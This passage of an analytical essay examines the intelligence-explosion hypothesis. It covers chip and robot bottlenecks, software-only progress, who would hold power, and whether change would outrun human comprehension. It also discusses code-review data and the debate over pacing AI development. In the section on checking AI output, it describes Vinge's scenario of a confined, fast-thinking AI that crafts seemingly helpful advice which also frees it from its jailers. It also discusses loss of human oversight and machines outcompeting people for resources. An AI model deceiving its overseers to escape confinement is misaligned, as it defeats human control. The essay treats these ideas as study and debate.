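The chip production loop has barely started. Robots already carry silicon wafers inside modern chip factories, but people still build the factories and the machines they use. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024. If every cycle took that long, the loop would run only about twice in a decade.

Another constraint is ASML, the only company that makes the machines that pattern the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Each machine has about 100,000 parts, and ASML delivers a few dozen a year. An AI that wanted many more chip factories would first have to expand production of the lenses, lasers and mirrors for these machines, and then of the machines themselves.

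The number of robots isn't growing very quickly either. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, 9% more than the year before. At that rate, the number would take eight years to double, which is longer than the last doubling took. Most of these robots also repeat a fixed set of movements, while construction workers have to deal with a site that changes every day.

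### Whether software alone is enough

The main disagreement about premise 5 is whether software could drive an explosion while the amount of hardware stays the same. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argued that it could not. He started from Bostrom's formula, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, but linearly if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence.

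Benthall then looked for resistance to self-improvement in one task, prediction, which he thought any intelligent system would need. A system can make its calculations more accurate only until they are exact, and faster only up to the speed of its hardware. It can't improve its starting assumptions without evidence, because any such change would be a guess. That leaves better data and faster hardware, and the system has to get both from the outside world. Benthall concluded that an explosion was unlikely, though he said the argument was not decisive.

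His limits are real, but they show only that software improvement must end somewhere, and progress since then suggests that the end was a long way off. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If the estimate of 12 orders of magnitude is even half right, most of the possible improvement is still to come.

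Benthall was more accurate about what limits researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Without extra chips, researchers might have good ideas that they can't test. Some of the progress that people attribute to better algorithms may also have come from better data, and some algorithms save a lot of computing only in very large models, which need more chips.

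More recently, El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that sixty years after Good's paper, nobody had observed sustained, autonomous self-improvement. By his account, attempts produced modest gains for one or two rounds and then levelled off, and human researchers invented every major new design. He also pointed out that yearly gains on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on research rose almost fivefold. The test figures are weak evidence, because gains have to shrink as scores approach 100%. His first point has held up better. AI has taken on far more of the research since he wrote, but it still does none of it with full autonomy.

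According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks shortages of energy and chips are unlikely to stall AI progress because the curves of AI progress show no sign of flattening. But those curves come from years when computing power was also growing quickly, with the amount used to train leading models increasing four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Nobody has seen how fast AI would improve if the supply of chips stopped growing, so the curves can't show whether software alone would be enough to sustain progress.

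Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI company could test this directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. If extra labour achieved little without extra computing power, the software loop would probably stall when chips ran short. A cheaper test would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest would be to ask research managers what they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

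Whether software improvements alone are enough also affects how much molecular manufacturing matters. If they are, AI could become far more capable than people on ordinary chips, and would then be well placed to develop molecular manufacturing. If they are not, faster hardware would be much more valuable, but the AI trying to develop it would be weaker. Molecular manufacturing might therefore be hardest to develop in the case where it is most important to the hypothesis.

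### Who would hold power

An explosion driven by software would give the most power to whoever already owned the most AI chips and the best algorithms. Davidson and colleagues think that such an explosion would probably happen in the United States, where most AI computing power is, and that a single company might pull far ahead. They warn that the leaders of such a project could use AI to carry out a coup.

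If better chips were also necessary, the leading AI companies would depend on suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which could demand a say. If the explosion required many more factories too, power would spread further, to countries with large industries, plenty of energy and few building restrictions. Davidson and colleagues name China and the Gulf states. They think authoritarian governments might have an advantage at this stage, partly because such governments may be able to make their populations save and invest more.

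Speed matters as well as ownership, because faster progress makes any lead more valuable. When effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company three months ahead of its rival has about 1.8 times as much of it. If progress were ten times as fast, the same lead would give the company more than 300 times as much. Ord expects this to make a winner-take-all contest more likely.

People outside the industry have some power too, as long as AI needs buildings and electricity. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

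Molecular manufacturing could concentrate the power that the slower loops spread out. Chipmaking is spread over many countries because no single one has all the necessary skills and machines. A company whose factory could copy itself and make processors from simple chemicals would no longer need TSMC, ASML or their suppliers. It would still need land, energy and raw materials, so a government that controlled those could stop it from expanding.

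## What it means for change to outrun human comprehension

Premise 6 is that the change would outrun human comprehension. This could mean that events happen too fast to follow, that designs are too complex to understand, that nobody can predict the future, or that nobody can check or correct what the machines do. Writers often treat these four claims as one, but any of them can be true while the others are false. Very fast machines would almost certainly make events hard to follow. Whether people could still check and correct the machines matters much more for safety, but there is little direct evidence about it.

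### Four claims under one phrase

Kurzweil's version of the claim is mainly about speed. He defines the singularity as a future period when "the pace of technological change will be so rapid, its impact so deep" that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expects growth to stay finite but to become so steep that, to people who had not enhanced their own minds, it would seem to "rupture the fabric of human history".

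In 1998 Yudkowsky separated how strange the future will be from how soon it will arrive. He asked whether the world would be unknowable to present-day people in a million or a billion years. Anyone who said yes already believed that technology could pass beyond human understanding, and was disputing only the date. He then argued that fast minds could bring the date much closer by doing a billion subjective years of work in a short time. At the millionfold speed-up Drexler thought possible, a million years of thought would take one calendar year, though a billion would still take a thousand. He also treated years of thinking as years of progress, but some of the work has to wait for experiments.

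Vinge wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their unknowable worlds millions of years away, but now even careful extrapolation led to something unknowable quite soon. Vinge did not think speed alone would cause this. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. A dog's mind running at high speed might live through a thousand years without a single human insight, so he thought strong superhumanity was the better guide to what would follow.

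*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for national security policy, argues that AI development could become too fast for people to check and correct. In its example, ten thousand copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace would do the work of a million researchers. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, the loop of AI improving AI might accelerate "beyond human comprehension and oversight". The paper warns that people who lost control could not return to a safer arrangement.

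A tenfold speed-up would not by itself put AI research beyond comprehension. A specialist who now reads ten papers a week would have to read a hundred, which is too many for one person but manageable for a team with good summaries. The danger to oversight is greater because, during a six-month safety test, the field would make as much progress as it now makes in five years. The AI being tested might be long out of date by the time the test finished.

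### Hanson's challenge

In 1998 Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's essay from a group of writers, and Vinge replied to each. Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become a "mental block" that stopped clever people from thinking about the future beyond a certain point. He argued that any creature with human-level cognition could understand higher minds at least in general terms, if perhaps slowly.

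Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He said he had never meant that anything would become infinite, and he made the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but he found it more plausible than before that the conscious part of a superhuman mind would be not much deeper than a person's but have extraordinarily good intuition. People could then understand such a mind's choices without being able to follow the processing behind them.

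Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, thought most thoughtful people would accept the milder claim that their descendants might become hard to imagine over a billion years, and said the dispute was about timing. Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman AI, and Hanson thought Vinge had given too little argument for it. If Vinge's idea was that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking, history seemed to contradict it. Progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress.

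Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) took up the argument on the Extropians' mailing list that September. Hal Finney, a programmer, replied that computers might so far have been too weak to make much difference. He also thought that laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could adopt them, leaving some people racing ahead and others hanging back. Hanson answered that people had always had more ideas than they could put into practice, and that this had long limited growth.

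Finney's reply about weak computers has held up, since AI now does much of the work at the companies that build it. But as Hanson pointed out, adoption still limits the kind of change that most people would experience. An AI could discover a thousand new materials in a week, but people who never encountered any of them would have no change to comprehend.

### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

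A chess player facing a much stronger computer program can't predict its moves. If she could, she would be able to play just as well herself. But she can predict the result. In the standard rating system, a program rated 800 points above its opponent should score about 99 points in every 100 games.

The prediction works because she knows the program's goal. Someone who knew only that it was very good at some unknown game could predict neither its moves nor the result. Similarly, the future would be much harder to predict if people did not know an advanced AI's goals. If its goal were clear, greater intelligence could make the outcome easier to foresee, even though the AI's methods would be harder to predict.

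Finney made a similar point about the common claim that people would understand superhuman minds no better than insects understand people. A butterfly understands nothing about human behaviour, but it successfully predicts some of it when it avoids large animals, including humans. Fleas and cockroaches do even better and thrive in human homes. So people might predict some simple things about a superhuman mind without understanding its thoughts. Those predictions may not protect them, though, just as a cockroach's instincts don't prepare it for insecticide.

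Physics also allows some predictions about machines that nobody has designed yet, which is the basis of Drexler's exploratory engineering. For example, Landauer's limit implies that a computer running on one kilowatt at room temperature can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^23 bits a second, whatever its design. A reversible computer could calculate while erasing fewer bits, but it would run into other limits. If growth slows at such a ceiling, people could know roughly how much computing power an intelligence explosion would end with, without knowing what anyone would use it for.

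### What insiders and outsiders would see

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Hutter (2012) asked who would notice an intelligence explosion. He imagined a society of software minds living in a simulated world. If faster computers sped up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants would notice no change, and an hour-long conversation would still seem to take an hour. Only an inhabitant who could observe the real world would see a difference, because everything outside would appear to slow down.

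Extra computing power could add more inhabitants to a simulated world. Their society might then invent things faster, but no individual would become cleverer. If the extra power sped up the minds but not their surroundings, each mind would have more time to think about every observation. Molecular manufacturing would be partly like this, because the AI's thinking could speed up a great deal while chemical reactions and deliveries would not speed up with it.

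People outside would see the activity get faster and faster. For a while they could record it and play it back in slow motion, but they would fall further behind all the time. The delay grows quickly with speed:

| How much faster the minds run | Time needed to replay one recorded hour |
|---|---|
| 100 times | About 4 days |
| 10,000 times | About 14 months |
| 1 million times | About 114 years |

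Watching a recording in slow motion would help outsiders follow events that were merely fast, but not events that were also too complex for them. Hutter considers whether intelligence has an upper limit, as it does in noughts and crosses, where extra intelligence cannot beat perfect play. He doubts that people are already close to such a limit, but if they were, they could understand a slow recording of the most advanced minds.

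Hutter expects that outsiders would eventually be unable to record everything. They might measure only overall quantities such as heat, and the process would look like an unusual physical event, not a society. He supports this with a result from information theory, that perfectly compressed data looks like random noise. Compression works by removing patterns, so perfectly compressed data has none left to see. But this shows only that an outsider can't read the data without the decompression method. Insiders could supply the method, or send explanations slowly enough for people to absorb, as Hutter says they might choose to. Whether outsiders lose track would therefore depend partly on what the insiders wanted.

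Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be invisible from both inside and outside, and he asks whether it would then have happened at all. Under the combined hypothesis, the answer seems fairly clearly to be yes, because new machines and materials would keep arriving in the outside world. People could measure what these did even if they had no idea how anyone had designed them.

### Using what nobody fully understands

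People already rely on many things that no individual understands completely. Damien Sullivan, another member of the mailing list, gave the examples of a Boeing 747 and Microsoft Excel. He argued that companies had long made products too complex for any one person to understand, so in this sense the singularity had already happened. But the 747's designers each understood a part, and together they could explain why every part was there. A design from a superhuman AI might have parts that no group of people could explain.

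Neural networks are already an intermediate case, because engineers understand how they train a network but can't read its billions of numbers and work out why it gave a particular answer. Vinge suggested watching for something like this in his 1998 replies. If engineers kept writing software as precisely planned code, he expected the complexity to become unmanageable and progress to stall. If they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology, he thought the singularity was probably on its way, and that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in biological terms. Neural networks began to dominate AI research about fourteen years after his replies.

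Complexity could also prevent the explosion, as in Vinge's scenario where chip designs become too complex for their human designers to understand. But human comprehension limits progress only while people do the designing. Premise 6 therefore depends on AI taking over the design work, not just on the technology being complicated.

### Checking what people could not have found

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Nobody has a practical way to recover two 300-digit prime numbers from their product using today's computers. But if a superhuman AI supplied the primes, an ordinary laptop could multiply them and confirm the answer almost instantly, even if nobody understood the AI's method.

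This kind of check shows that a result does what it should, but not that it does nothing else. Vinge used this problem to argue against Drexler's idea of confining advanced AI and examining its results before using them. He imagined a prisoner locked in a house by people who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could spend ten years preparing advice for them while only about five minutes passed outside. Vinge was sure that someone in this position could come up with "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free. The jailers might check that the advice worked and still miss its other purpose.

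The difficulty is smaller for simple results, where less can be hidden. A pair of prime numbers is about as safe as a result can be, while accepting the design of a self-copying factory because it passed a test would be far more dangerous. People could reduce the risk by asking for simpler designs, or by having a separate AI look for hidden features, but the second AI would also need checking. They would probably have to accept worse products for the sake of safety, and Vinge expected competition to discourage this.

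### What changes when machines redesign matter

In Hutter's account, change becomes incomprehensible as the fast minds design better computers and better machines for making them, and robots carry out the designs. People are too slow to help, and before long they can only watch "some massive but incomprehensible transformation of matter". This could be an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes better and better computers until it reaches the limits of physics, or an outward one, in which more and more matter becomes computers. Hutter finds the inward kind interesting to watch, but thinks the outward kind would threaten everyone else, because the machines would compete with people for resources and win.

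Molecular manufacturing could improve the chips in a data centre and leave everything outside much as it was. Factories that copied themselves, however, would soon affect the places where people live. If one of Drexler's desktop factories and all its copies each made another every hour, there would be 256 factories after its owner had slept for eight hours. People would then have only an hour to discuss what to do before the number doubled again.

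Changes to matter are usually harder to undo than changes to software. An engineer who has kept the old version of a program can restore it in minutes. A fast factory might rebuild a bridge from its plans within days, but it could not restore a forest, because nobody has a record of how the forest was arranged.

The difference is one of degree, because software already controls physical things. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how an attacker could make large numbers of digital thermostats switch on and off together, causing power surges that burn out electrical transformers, which can take years to replace. They also warn that a society could come to depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would do too much harm. Molecular manufacturing would make burned-out transformers easier to replace, since a factory could build new ones quickly, but it would also make many more kinds of damage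 possible.

Large-scale changes to matter would at least be hard to hide. Satellites could easily detect the heat from a billion of Drexler's factories, while an AI secretly rewriting its own software would leave far fewer signs. People might therefore know that something had gone badly wrong in the physical world without understanding it, and whether they could stop it would depend on how much warning they had.

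### How code review has fallen behind

Programmers normally ask a colleague to read a proposed change before adding it to a program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) compares a company's records from before and after it told its staff to double their output with the help of AI. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

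He and colleagues also compared changes written by AI with other changes, allowing for who submitted them, when, and how large they were. The company accepted both kinds at the same rate. But after the order, changes written by AI drew about 9% more comments from human reviewers and took about 20% longer from first human review to acceptance. The company kept up by letting some changes skip human review, rather than by getting people to review faster.

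People may have reviewed more code in total, even though they reviewed a smaller share of it. At the level of AI use reached by April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that each developer was submitting 1.8 times as many changes. If that increase applies to the same period as the fall in the share reviewed, people were reviewing nearly 40% more changes than before, and the number no person reviewed had grown about fivefold.

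Code quality did not obviously suffer. The number of changes per developer that reversed an earlier change rose 1.4-fold, less than the increase in changes overall. The code may have been as good as before, or problems may have gone unnoticed because fewer people were looking.

Developers elsewhere report similar pressure. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), they described more and larger changes to review, and colleagues who took too little care with their AI-written code. They said this could lead to tiredness and to shallow or skipped reviews. Many found AI reviewers useful, but in the survey, using them was not linked to less difficulty keeping up.

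This evidence is of very little use in judging the larger claim. The company had too little reviewer time, but nothing suggests that its reviewers couldn't understand the code. It could have hired more reviewers or asked for less output, and its programmers could still cancel a bad change. The study also covers only one company, without comparing it to a similar company that wasn't under the order. It does show that people can give up some oversight through an ordinary management decision, long before any machine is beyond their understanding. This fits the warning from Hendrycks and colleagues that people may lose control in small steps, each of which saves time or money.

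### The dispute over pacing

If the main problem is speed, slowing down is an obvious response. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

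Amodei argued for pacing in a September 2026 essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Three days later, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

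Zuckerberg's example shows that a company can slow down by itself when it sees a problem, but not that every company would, especially if a rival was about to release something better. Amodei's proposal would deal with that pressure, but only if the companies and governments involved could trust one another. Hendrycks and colleagues had already argued in 2025 that voluntary halts would fail, because militaries want the most dangerous abilities and nobody could verify that the other side had stopped. This is a serious objection to an international agreement, but much less so to outside evaluators, who would be useful even in a single company.

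Slowing development would help most with the problems of speed and oversight. Reviewers would have more time to read, and safety tests could finish before the next model arrived. It would help less with designs that people couldn't understand however long they studied them, although researchers could use the extra time to look for ways to check them.

Molecular manufacturing would make any agreement on the pace of development harder to enforce. Training the most capable AI now takes huge data centres, which satellites can see, and chips from a handful of suppliers. Someone with a desktop factory that could make processors would need neither, at least until there were enough machines for their heat to be detected.
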